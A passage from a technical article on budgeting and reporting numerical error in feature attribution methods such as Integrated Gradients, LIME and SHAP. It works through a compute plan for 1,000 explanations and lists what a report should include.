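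Results look more stable than they are when repeated runs share samples. In one check, Achara and colleagues compared an average over three collections of reference prompts with averages that each left out one collection, and they point out that these calculations are not independent. If the three collections have independent errors of equal size, the typical difference in this comparison is half the difference between two runs that each use a separate set of three collections.

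Finally, with a budget large enough to keep numerical error small, the user should vary the defining settings over a defensible range, such as half and double the kernel width or a second plausible baseline. In the medical case above, the words giving the test result received 2% of the total attribution with ordinary prompts as baselines and 53% with the aligned prompt, although both calculations had passed the numerical checks. A claim that the test result dominated the explanation would therefore hold only with the aligned baseline. Part of the difference between the two percentages arises because words that are identical in the input and the aligned baseline automatically score 0.

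### A budget for 1,000 explanations

Suppose a user needs 1,000 IG explanations, and a pilot suggests that 64 steps are enough for most inputs and 512 for nearly all. The user could run 512 steps on every input, or run 64 steps first and then start a new 512-step run for each input that fails the test. This example assumes that 10% fail, which is not a measured rate.

| Plan | Calculation | Gradient evaluations |
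|---|---|---|
| 512 steps for all | 1,000 × 512 | 512,000 |
| 64 steps for all, 512 more for the 10% that fail | 1,000 × 64 + 100 × 512 | 115,200 |

The staged plan takes 22.5% of the computation. If one gradient evaluation takes 20 milliseconds, the plan finishes in 38 minutes instead of 2 hours and 50 minutes. It would save computation as long as fewer than 87.5% of the inputs failed.

The number of gradient evaluations needed for testing depends on the quadrature rule. With the right-hand rule, the doubling test needs no extra gradients, and the 512-step runs can reuse the 64 points already evaluated, which reduces the total to 108,800. With Gauss-Legendre quadrature, comparing 32 and 64 steps on every input would add 32,000 evaluations and bring the total to 147,200.

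The assumed failure rate is uncertain even after a pilot. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen pilot cases fail, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%, and the staged plan would take about 90,000 to 156,000 evaluations. A pilot that deliberately includes many difficult cases would overestimate the rate, so the user should estimate it from the random cases only.

The staged plan is less accurate than the uniform plan because most of its explanations use only 64 steps, and some may have passed the test by chance. The user can check for this by rerunning 50 randomly chosen explanations that passed, using 512 steps each, which takes 25,600 evaluations. If none of the 50 changes by more than the tolerance, the rate of false passes is probably below 6%. With this check, the staged plan takes 140,800 evaluations, a little over a quarter of the number the uniform plan needs.

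### What to report

A reader needs enough information to rerun the explanation and judge its error. The table gives an invented example for the lender with 1,000 rejected applicants.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Explained output | log-odds of rejection |
| Defining settings | IG along a straight line; baseline is a typical approved applicant, with all values listed |
| Budget | right-hand rule; 64 steps for 900 applicants and 512 for 100 |
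| Software | library and version, number format, every default that affects the scores |
| Test and tolerance | gap below 2%; same top four features with half the steps |
| Remaining error | median gap of 0.4% and maximum of 1.9% among explanations that passed |
| Failures | 11 applicants still failed at 512 steps; their explanations carry a warning |
| Sensitivity | a second approved applicant as baseline changed the top four features for 62 applicants |

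For a sampling method, the report should also give the seeds, the number of background rows and how the user chose them, and the standard errors of the scores. For LIME, it should give the distance measure along with the kernel width, as well as the feature selection method. By default, the LIME package adds features one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer, but ranks them by weight for seven or more. Asking for seven features instead of six can therefore change which others appear.

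The software version matters because defaults change, as SHAP's default selection of ten features did. The number format can matter too. In one of Achara and colleagues' calculations for Llama-2-7B, the 16-bit format FP16 produced infinite or undefined values, while BF16, also a 16-bit format, gave finite scores.

Failures belong in the report even when they are few. If the lender dropped the 11 unconverged explanations without comment, the maximum gap of 1.9% would appear to apply to all 1,000 applicants. The missing cases are also unlikely to be random, since steep or oscillating gradients make some inputs harder to explain.
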